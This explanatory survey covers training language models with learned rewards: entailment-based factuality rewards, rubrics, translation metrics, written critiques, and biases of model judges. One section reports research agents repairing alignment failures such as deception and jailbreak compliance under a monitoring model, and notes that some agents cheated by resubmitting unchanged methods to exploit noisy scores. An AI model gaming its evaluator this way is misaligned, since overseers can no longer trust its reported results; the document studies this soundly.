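*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier test of an entailment model as a reward, in which the drift penalty had a visible effect. The test used XSum, a set of BBC articles whose opening sentences serve as summaries. Those sentences often contain facts missing from the rest of the article, so a model that imitates them learns to make things up. The reward combined the drift penalty with the entailment model's log-probability that the article entails the finished summary.

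For each of 100 articles, three people answered yes-or-no questions about every summary. The table compares the trained policies with ordinary training and with training only on reference summaries that the entailment model accepted. All figures are percentages except ROUGE-2 and length.

| Training | Supported, by the entailment model | Supported, by raters | Salient, by raters | ROUGE-2 | Words |
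|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 22.8 | 21.7 |
| Filtered summaries | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 21.4 | 20.7 |
| Reward, stronger penalty | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 22.4 | 20.1 |
| Reward, weaker penalty | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 20.0 | 17.7 |

With the weaker penalty, the share of supported summaries rose by 31 points according to the entailment model and by 29 according to people. The gain was therefore real, and not merely a result of the policy exploiting the entailment model. But the entailment model was far more lenient than the raters, who were instructed to answer "no" for any slight deviation, so its figure of 94.7% makes the problem look closer to solved than the raters' judgements do. ROUGE-2 fell, but this matters little here because it measures overlap with the reference summaries, and raters found that only 23.6% of those had full support. The two reward-trained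 models also sampled their text with different amounts of randomness, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference between them.

For long answers to open questions, a reward for accuracy alone leaves room for irrelevant facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore tested a reward with three parts:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

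T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number of those claims that are supported. The first term measures accuracy, the second measures detail, and the third measures relevance and general quality. Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero and penalises very short answers. An answer with one claim, which is supported, scores 1/2 on the first term, while an answer with 50 supported claims out of 50 scores 50/51.

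The study lets readers compare all three uses of a score on one task. Every trained model in the table was first fine-tuned on the best of ten answers.

| Further training | Claims with support (%) | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| None after fine-tuning | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
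| GRPO, accuracy | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| GRPO, accuracy and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| GRPO, accuracy and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| GRPO, all three | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |

The DPO pairs reflected only accuracy, so the fair comparison is with GRPO trained only on accuracy. GRPO did modestly better on every measure. Most of its advantage in the final preference test came from adding relevance to the reward, which raised its result from 43.5% to 54.4%. A developer who uses DPO might get part of that benefit by choosing pairs for relevance too.

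The training reward used Llama models, while GPT-4o did the final comparisons and VeriScore's own fine-tuned models produced the final factuality scores. Using different models makes it less likely that the policy merely learned to suit one judge model, but the training and final factuality checks both use VeriScore's method, and nobody checked the results by hand. To check claims during training, the researchers cut VeriScore's time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

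Chen, Asai and colleagues tried a simpler reward for Qwen3 models. A verifier compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Training the eight-billion-parameter model with this reward cut the share of false claims in its long answers from 76.2% to 45.8%, compared with 51.7% for a VeriScore reward and 66.9% for DPO. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for the VeriScore reward. Qwen3-32B gave the rewards during training, and GPT-4.1 models extracted and checked the claims in the final test.

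After training with a reward given only for fully correct answers, the models made nearly as many correct claims as before and far fewer false ones. This reward could have favoured short answers, because each extra claim is another chance to fail. If each claim is right 95% of the time, an answer with 20 claims passes 36% of the time and one with 50 claims only 8%. The drift penalty and early stopping may have prevented this shortening by keeping the models close to their old style.

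The same reward gives both "I don't know" and a correct answer a 1. A policy could therefore earn the maximum reward by refusing every question. It need not do so, because under the formula for the best policy, answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the starting model. Suppose the model answers one question correctly 90% of the time, wrongly 9% and with "I don't know" 1%. If training eliminates the wrong answers, it answers correctly about 99% of the time. If it instead started at 1% correct, 90% wrong and 9% "I don't know", it would now say "I don't know" 90% of the time. Chen, Asai and colleagues found roughly this behaviour on short questions. The share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, and accuracy held up when they told the model to guess.

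The two studies reached different conclusions about whether graded factuality rewards make answers less helpful, possibly because their base models and reward details differed. Later work, including *Only Say What You Know* (2026), has used both rewards as points of comparison.

### Rubrics as rewards

Many tasks need more than factual accuracy, and a rubric can include the other requirements in the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. Larger OpenAI models used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. Qwen then wrote 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. Adding up the weighted verdicts on individual criteria worked, but the best version had GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10.

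The main baseline used the same judge and scale without a rubric. In relative terms, the rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher than this baseline on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

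| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's score alone | 23.9 |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |

A reference answer alone raised the score by about 8 points, and so did a rubric alone. Using both raised it by 12, so their benefits overlap, presumably because both describe what a good answer should contain. The criteria mattered more than their weights. Removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important than others did not lower the score (38.8%, against 37.2% with the full rubric), while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

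Rubrics also helped some weaker judges. When a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the rewards, the resulting policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With the 14-billion-parameter version as judge, the policy scored 25.0% with rubrics and 24.9% without, so the benefit has no simple relationship to judge size.

GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards in the main experiments and also graded the HealthBench results, so some of the HealthBench gain may reflect what this judge tends to score highly. This is less of a concern for GPQA, where the questions are multiple choice and a program extracts the chosen option, using GPT-4o only when the program can't find one. The gain on GPQA is much smaller, though GPQA is also a different kind of test.

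Rubrics can supplement a check of the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one study in which rule-based rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open questions worked better together than either did alone. It describes another that used rubrics to penalise faulty mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

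### Translation metrics and a model's own agreement

A learned translation metric can serve as a reward in the same way. Shu and colleagues used BLEURT as a reward and got modest gains. Gehrmann notes that translation researchers have also used metrics to choose among outputs without training the model, much like best-of-n.

Su and colleagues train a policy to write peer reviews by rewarding it for matching an expert. They chose this reward over BLEU, which misses technical nuance, and over a model judge, whose scores can vary with the model and the prompt. The reward also checks the review's citations against the log of the policy's literature searches, so an invented paper earns no credit. They report deeper reasoning and more accurate citations, but they describe the reward and the evaluation as one unified system, which makes the test less independent.

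A reward does not need outside information. A developer could group a policy's answers to a question by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and reward each answer with its group's share of the samples. If seven of ten answers are Canberra, two are Sydney and one is Melbourne, the rewards are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the average over the ten answers is 0.54. Only Canberra's reward is above the average, so training makes the correct answer more common. Gunjal and colleagues mention related work that uses a model's own confidence as the reward.

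But like semantic entropy, this reward fails when the model has learned something false. If the model answers Sydney 98% of the time, most groups of ten answers are unanimous and cause no update. When Canberra appears once in a group, it gets a reward of 0.1 while the nine Sydney answers each get 0.9. Its advantage is therefore −3.0, and training makes the only correct answer less likely. Africa and Mani (2026) argue in *Consistency training can entrench misalignment* that training a model to behave consistently can also strengthen bad tendencies it already has.

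*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces this danger by basing the reward on facts that the starting model has stated and the researchers have verified. They prepare this checklist of facts in advance and train a separate model to estimate truthfulness, so the policy can train without live web searches.

### Repairing failures found after training

In the experiments described so far, researchers designed the reward. In 2026, AI agents also began to design the training, using evaluation scores to find out what worked. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias.

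A larger test followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. An earlier version had the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure, some with rules and others with a judge. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

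closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of this percentage across benchmarks, so a method can't succeed by fixing the failure on only some of them. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero.

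Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, in a loop:

1. Read a survey of earlier research and the results that the other agents have posted.
2. Propose a training method and write its code, which a monitoring model must approve.
3. Train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. Receive scores from a separate evaluator, post them and try again.

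The agents never saw the test questions. The rules also barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and the evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. The agents used the benchmark scores to decide which training methods to keep, not to train the small model directly. This amounts to best-of-n selection among training methods.

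Most of the methods were familiar. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. According to Anthropic, the agents got cleaner examples of such answers by using activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal state as it writes. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference training, mostly DPO. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

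The models also improved on tests that the agents had not been optimising. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also did better on almost every failure in Petri, a tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the result did not generalise, which suggests that the variety of graders was essential.

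The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and passed it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' ideas closed 20%. But the researchers could not see results or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they note that picking the highest of many noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards. They see it as evidence for a division of labour, with agents finding promising methods and people refining them. A fairer test would let people revise their ideas after seeing results,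 or compare their ideas with the agents' first attempts.

The agents sometimes exploited the noise deliberately. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best dataset, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising for the Petri score, so this result is weaker evidence of generalisation than the tests on small models. It also covers only the ten chosen failures, while Anthropic's full training has many other aims.

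This kind of repair requires a good test for the failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept this limit and claim success only for failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

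## Does written criticism teach more than a score?

A judge often writes several sentences about an answer before it gives a verdict, but most of the training described so far discards them, and the policy learns only from the score. Constitutional AI is an exception, since it trains on answers that a model has revised in response to criticism.

A maths problem shows what the number leaves out. It asks for 1,970 positive whole numbers that add up to 2,007 and have the largest possible sum of cubes. The best choice is one 38 and 1,969 ones, which gives 54,872 + 1,969 = 56,841. In an example from Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, a model made this choice, added up wrongly and answered 59,110. It could receive either of these as feedback:

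- Score: 0.
- Comment (shortened): The method is right, but 54,872 + 1,969 is 56,841. Check the addition.

The score would also be 0 if the model had picked the wrong numbers or written nothing. If other answers in its group were right, GRPO would make every step of this solution less likely, including the correct ones. The comment separates the method from the slip, so a revision can fix the slip without changing the method. But a comment takes more work to produce than a score, and it can be wrong in more ways.

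### Revising an answer without outside help

The simplest way to use criticism leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes an answer, criticises it, and uses the criticism to revise it, repeating the last two steps several times.

A model that criticizes its own answer has no information it lacked when it wrote the answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often failed to fix their own reasoning without outside information. Review can even lower accuracy. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right, and on review it corrects a fifth of its wrong answers but spoils a tenth of its right ones. Its accuracy falls to 76%, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

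Language models seem to find it harder to locate a mistake than to fix it, as Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) conclude in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them!* Later methods therefore use outside information. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) sorts the sources of this information into trained critic models, external knowledge such as retrieved documents, and tools that run or check the output.

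### When correct feedback isn't enough

Outside information does not guarantee a correction either. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models almost ideal help. Whenever a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, using the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. A filter masked the final answer if the explanation revealed it. The model then tried the question again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in view.

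The loop stopped at the first right answer, so accuracy could only rise, and retrying alone would account for some of the rise. The effect of written comments is therefore better measured against a version in which the model was told only that its answer was wrong. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% with written comments and about 47% without them, a difference of eight problems. On GPQA, the figures were 96.5% and about 86%.

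Yet every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by applying all the good comments. The best models ended 15% to 25% short on AIME and 3% to 8% short on GPQA. On four of the tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds. Depending on the task and version, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude failing to apply a clear and accurate comment, and most of the rest to poor comments. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time.

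Jiang and colleagues call this failure feedback resistance. The term may overstate how much the models resisted feedback, because a model that cannot carry out a long calculation will still fail after an accurate comment about it. Some of the failures do look like resistance, though. On multiple-choice questions, the models often went back to an option they had already been told was wrong. With four options, ruling out the rejected ones would give the right answer by the fourth attempt.

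The researchers also had the Llama 4 models write 25 new answers each round and discard any that repeated an earlier mistake. This raised accuracy but didn't close the gap. They found no link between the failures and a model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps, so the cause remains unknown.

### How much a comment has to say

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones correct themselves more easily. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in o3's answers to 500 hard prompts, mainly in programming, mathematics and logic. Some errors removed a crucial detail. For example, a database command that deletes inactive accounts lost its condition, so it would delete every account. Other errors reversed cause and effect, swapped one name for another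 or inverted a logical condition.

Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the damaged answers, either without a comment or with one of three kinds. For the database command, the three comments might be "this is wrong", "this deletes every account" and "add the condition that limits it to inactive accounts". A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had repaired the error, and its verdicts agreed well with human ones (kappa of 0.81). The table gives the percentage of errors repaired.

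| Comment | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Something is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

The results in the top row are much better than those from 2023 would suggest. But the errors were planted in someone else's good answer, not made by the models being tested. Gemini 3 Flash had planted them, so they may have been unusually easy for it to spot. A model's own mistakes are more likely to come from missing knowledge.

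The smaller model gains more percentage points from comments, but it also has more errors left to fix. The two models' gains are similar as a share of the errors that remained without any comment. Saying only "this is wrong" removed about a quarter of those errors for Gemini and a fifth for Qwen. Saying what was wrong removed about half for Gemini and a third for Qwen, and saying how to fix it removed roughly two-thirds for both. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the content of the comment. However, Qwen failed to repair 19% of the errors even when the comment explained how.

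Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer. Gemini resolved 89% of the complaints when given the user's comment, compared with 70% without it, and Qwen resolved 53%, compared with 26%. These figures are much less reliable, because the automatic check agreed poorly with people on this data (a kappa of 0.24). The researchers also had to discard about half of the comments because these expressed personal wishes, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Such a comment can improve the next reply to that user, but a developer would not want to train a model to apply one user's preference to everyone.

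A judge may not detect an improvement that came from a comment. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged pairs of revisions without seeing the comment. In 205 pairs from Gemini 3 Flash, only the revision made with the comment had repaired the planted error, and the judge preferred it 54.6% of the time. The same judge almost always preferred an original answer to its damaged copy when the planted error was the only difference between them. In the revised pairs, the unrepaired error was one of many differences.

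Errors that a model cannot find by itself are also harder for it to judge. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of Qwen's revisions in which one had fixed the error and the other had not. Gemini picked the corrected one 87.7% of the time when it had been able to repair the error without help, and 72.2% when it had needed the comment. This may explain why Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), who compared revisions using a reward model, concluded that user feedback was a noisy signal for learning. A fairer test checks whether the revision fixed the particular problem the comment raised.

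### Rewriting the prompt

A comment on one answer does not by itself improve later answers. One way to apply it to them is to revise the prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every question. Suppose a critic notes that the model answered several medical questions without asking which other medicines the patient takes. A prompt optimiser passes these comments to a language model, which adds a line about other medicines to the prompt. The optimiser then tests the new prompt on more questions and, if the results improve, uses it as the starting point for further revisions.

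Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed GEPA, a prominent optimiser of this kind, and claim in their paper's title that *Reflective Prompt Evolution Can Outperform Reinforcement Learning*. Prompt optimisation can also take far fewer attempts than training, because one comment can change the instructions immediately, while a score changes the weights only slightly.

Other results are more mixed. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used GEPA's approach as a baseline on two writing tasks. When Claude Haiku 4.5 planned research experiments, the approach produced 25% of the improvement that came from training on an expert's scores. When the smaller Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, it produced none.

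Song and colleagues tested another optimiser, *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025), on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It raised the model's score for stories from 4.20 to 8.25 out of 10, compared with 6.83 for GRPO. It barely changed the results on three kinds of logic puzzle, and the model still solved fewer than 6% of each. On a broader set of writing tasks, the score fell from 5.71 to 5.30. A plausible reading is that better instructions can help a model write stories that meet the graders' criteria, but can't give it reasoning ability it lacks.

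### Training a model on its own revisions

To make a model reason better, the criticism has to change its weights. Song and colleagues wanted a policy that learns from comments during training but does not need them afterwards, because users want a good answer the first time. Their objective is therefore the expected score of a first attempt:

maximise E[R(x, y)], where the policy sees only the prompt x when it writes y

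When GRPO trains a policy to maximize the total score of its first answer and its revision after a critique, the policy can raise that total just by getting better at using critiques. Song and colleagues propose two methods that improve the first answer more directly.

In self-distillation, the policy learns to give its revised answer without the critique:

1. The policy answers the prompt.
2. A larger model writes a critique of the answer.
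3. The policy reads the critique and writes a new answer, which must not mention the critique or the earlier attempt.
4. The update treats the new answer as if it were a reply to the original prompt alone. It makes the answer more likely if its score is above the average for first attempts, and less likely if it is below.

The choice of average in the last step greatly affects what the policy can learn. Suppose all eight first attempts at a problem fail and all eight revisions succeed. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from the first attempts because they all have the same score. Comparing the revisions with their own average also gives each an advantage of zero, although the policy still can't solve the problem unaided. Comparing them with the first attempts' average gives each revision an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1.

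The update in step 4 is not strictly correct, because the policy wrote the revision after seeing the critique. An exact method would multiply each update by the probability of the revision without the critique, divided by its probability with the critique. This ratio becomes extreme over a long answer. If each of 500 words were 2% less likely without the critique, the ratio would be about 0.00004. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and gave better results when they left the ratio out.

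The other method, feedback modelling, trains the policy to predict the critique. It adds a second loss to the reinforcement learning objective, −log p(critique | prompt, answer), which falls as the policy assigns the critic's words a higher probability. This helps most when success is rare. If a policy solves one problem in a thousand, it needs about a thousand attempts to get one reward, but every failed attempt provides a critique to learn from. After training, the policy can also criticise its own drafts. Doing so improved its answers further, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

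The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques. The table gives scores for a single answer without feedback. Puzzle and mathematics scores are percentages, and writing scores are out of 10. The mathematics results come from training on the DeepMath collection.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with critique and revision | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
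| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on puzzles and modest in mathematics. Simply adding critiques and revisions to GRPO usually did little to improve the first attempt, but on Binary Matrix it brought most of the improvement. One reason for the large gains is that critiques helped the policy when it got stuck. On Shortest Path, a policy trained with ordinary GRPO came to answer that no route existed, whatever the map. A critique could identify a specific square that the policy had wrongly treated as blocked.

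Song and colleagues tested whether the words mattered by replacing each critique with only a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect. Self-distillation then worked clearly less well on both tasks they tried, Knights and Knaves and mathematics. Since the policy, method and reward stayed the same, this is good evidence that the policy learned something from the written criticism that it did not learn from the verdict.

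Some of the gain may come from copying a stronger model's solutions rather than learning from its criticism. The critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the policy, and nothing stopped it from revealing the answer, as it did in the sum of cubes. The baselines in the table don't test this, because none of them trains the policy directly on the larger model's solutions.

A correct answer after a critique also doesn't prove that the policy understood the critique. In one Knights and Knaves example, the critic pointed out circular reasoning and suggested testing each assumption with a truth table. The revision introduced a truth table but didn't include one, then gave the correct answer "through process of elimination". Because the final answer earns the full reward, self-distillation would also make this empty reasoning more likely.

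### Training a cheaper grader on an expert's comments

A critic that comments on every training answer would be unaffordable if it were a human expert. Ye and Benton therefore use the expert's comments to train a cheaper grader, which then scores the policy's answers. Their "expert" is itself a model, Claude Opus 4.1 for short stories and Opus 4.5 for research plans. The policy and the cheaper grader both start from the same weaker model, Qwen3-8B for stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 for plans. The process runs as follows:

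1. The policy writes several thousand answers, and the expert gives each one a detailed critique and a score from 0 to 100.
2. The cheaper grader learns to imitate the expert's critiques and scores.
3. GRPO trains the policy on the cheaper grader's scores for a few hundred steps.
4. The expert comments on a sample of the policy's new answers, the grader learns from those comments, and training continues.

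The last step updates the grader as the policy changes. Ye and Benton retrained the story-writing policy from scratch with graders from different stages of this process. The policy reached the top score with graders from later rounds, but not with a grader that had seen comments only on the untrained policy's stories.

The main measure is the share of a performance gap that the policy recovers:

recovered = (score reached − score before) / (score from training directly on the expert − score before)

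All the scores in this formula come from the expert. For stories, training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 graded stories and raised the average score by 39 points. The widely reported recovery of about 80% therefore means a gain of about 31 points, with the expert grading up to 20 times fewer stories. It does not mean that 80% of the stories were good, or that people liked them. Anthropic's study of automated repairs also reports a share of the gap, but there 100% meant a perfect benchmark score.

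| Grader | Recovered, stories | Recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, same instructions as the expert | 8% | 39% |
| Weak model with a rubric based on the expert's comments | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Weak model trained on the expert's comments, less data | about 80% | 100% |
| Weak model trained on the expert's comments, more data | 100% | 100% |

Putting the expert's advice into the grader's prompt helped with stories but not with research plans. Training the grader's weights worked for both. Full recovery needed about a third as many expert grades as direct training for stories, and about a tenth as many for research plans.

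Ye and Benton ran two further tests to separate the effect of the comments from that of the scores. When they withheld the expert's scores and taught the grader from the comments alone, the policy still recovered about 80%. When they trained a grader on the scores alone, with as much data as the best version had, the policy's real quality began to fall within 200 steps of every update. However, the score-only grader predicted a number directly, while the others wrote a critique before scoring, so some of its weakness may come from not reasoning about the story. A grader that writes its own critiques but learns only from the expert's scores would be a better control.

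The 80% figure also comes from runs that became unstable. With less data, training on stories broke down in later rounds, and the researchers stopped it then. They think better settings might have prevented this, but they left the settings unchanged to keep the methods comparable. The ceiling is approximate too, because training directly on the expert's scores eventually made the stories repetitive, and the researchers chose where to cut it off. They ran each method only once or twice. A real expert would probably be less consistent than Opus, so it is hard to say how many human comments the method would need.

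### Teaching a judge which criteria matter

Comments can also improve the judges that produce scores. A judge is usually trained with a reward for correct verdicts. When it gets a verdict wrong, the reward doesn't show whether it chose the wrong criterion or applied the right one badly. But people who compare two answers often explain their choice in a sentence or two. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses these explanations to train judges.

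Their method runs the same model in two roles. The student reads two answers and writes a judgement. The teacher works through the student's judgement word by word with the human explanation in its prompt, and assigns probabilities to what the next word should be. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing their average KL divergence:

loss = (1/T) × Σ KL(student's next-word probabilities ‖ teacher's next-word probabilities)

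Here T is the number of words in the judgement. In one example, a person had found an answer "difficult to read". The student spread its probability over several criteria it could name next, while the teacher put almost all its probability on "Readability". Words that name or define criteria made up 16.7% of the judgements but 44.4% of the total loss, so the explanations mostly changed which criteria the judge used.

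Hong and colleagues found that training the student to copy the teacher at every word was not ideal. If the student splits its probability among four criteria and the teacher puts nearly all of its probability on one, the student may only memorise that word. In the reverse case, the student learns that several criteria could apply. The researchers therefore measure how far the teacher's entropy falls below the student's at each word, and leave out the 70% of words with the largest drop. The remaining words are mostly those where the explanation made the teacher's prediction less certain.

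The table gives accuracy in percent for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on two benchmarks that differ from its training data. The first three rows cover more subjective material, and the next two cover mathematics.

| Category | Trained on verdicts | Trained on explanations | Explanations, selected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Factuality | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| Focus | 80.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 |
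| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 95.6 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| Average over both benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

Explanations alone did not improve the judge on average. They made it better at subjective questions but worse at mathematics, where the criterion is obvious and the difficulty lies in checking the work. The average improved only when Hong and colleagues also selected a proportion of the words. They tried several proportions and 70% did best, but they chose it using the same benchmarks on which they measured the 2.3-point gain, so that gain may be slightly overstated.

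Hong and colleagues also used the judges to pick the best of eight pieces of creative writing. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared each pick with a reference text. It preferred the pick 55.6% of the time for the judge trained on verdicts, 61.2% for the one trained on explanations, and 63.2% with selected words. They did not train a policy with any of these judges. They warn that the method depends on explanations that identify the deciding criterion, so a remark like "this one is better overall" would teach the judge very little.

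### What a wrong comment can do

Suppose a policy correctly tells a patient to avoid alcohol, and a confident critic objects that the answer is overcautious and should give a safe limit. If the policy follows the comment, it will invent a limit. An undeserved low score could also push the policy away from the right answer, but wouldn't steer it towards that particular mistake.

The experiments above mostly used accurate comments, so they offer little direct evidence about the effect of persuasive errors. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which misleading feedback led models astray. In a related test, Hong and colleagues gave the teacher an explanation that belonged to a different pair of answers. The criteria the teacher was most confident about matched the real deciding criteria less closely, with an average embedding similarity of 0.65 instead of 0.71. However, an irrelevant explanation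 is a much milder problem than a convincing false one.

Whether a wrong comment affects the weights depends on the training method. Self-distillation has some protection because a separate reward scores each revision. If six of eight first attempts are right and a bad critique turns one of those six into a wrong answer, the revision's advantage is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, and training makes it less likely. This protection works for puzzles, where a program can check the answer, but works less well for stories if the judge that gives the reward shares the critic's mistake.

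Feedback modelling doesn't filter out false criticism, since the policy learns to predict the critic's words whether or not they are true. If the expert made a mistake in Ye and Benton's design, the cheaper grader would learn it and apply it to every answer. Because the expert also evaluates the final result, the mistake would count as an improvement.

Jiang and colleagues suggest training models to be more receptive to feedback, which is only safe if the critic is right more often than the model. If a critic is right 90% of the time, a model that always adopts its view will be too. This would help a model that starts at 80% and harm one that starts at 95%, unless the model also learns which comments to reject.

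## Which biases do model graders bring to their verdicts?

A model grader is biased when it regularly rewards a feature that doesn't make an answer better, such as length or layout. A policy can learn to exploit this kind of error. To isolate a bias, researchers give the grader pairs of answers that differ only in the suspected feature.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, a study in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, built such pairs from 50 questions and gave them to five judges. Neither answer in a pair should win, so any preference counts as bias:

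bias = share of pairs where the judge picks the answer with the feature − share where it picks the other

If a judge picks the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, picks the shorter in 10 and calls 10 ties, its length bias is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference.

Soumik's judges date from 2025 or earlier. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer ones: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 26B. Most of its tests are harsher because one answer is right and the wrong one has the attractive feature. The paper also tested two corrections. One adds a warning about the bias to the judge's instructions. In the other, self-debiasing, the judge checks its first verdict for signs of the bias and then decides again.

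### The order of the answers

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour either the first or the second answer because of its position. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes two ways to measure it. Position consistency is how often the judge picks the same answer after the two answers swap places, and preference fairness is how strongly its choices favour one position. A judge can be inconsistent without favouring either position if its verdicts flip towards each equally often.

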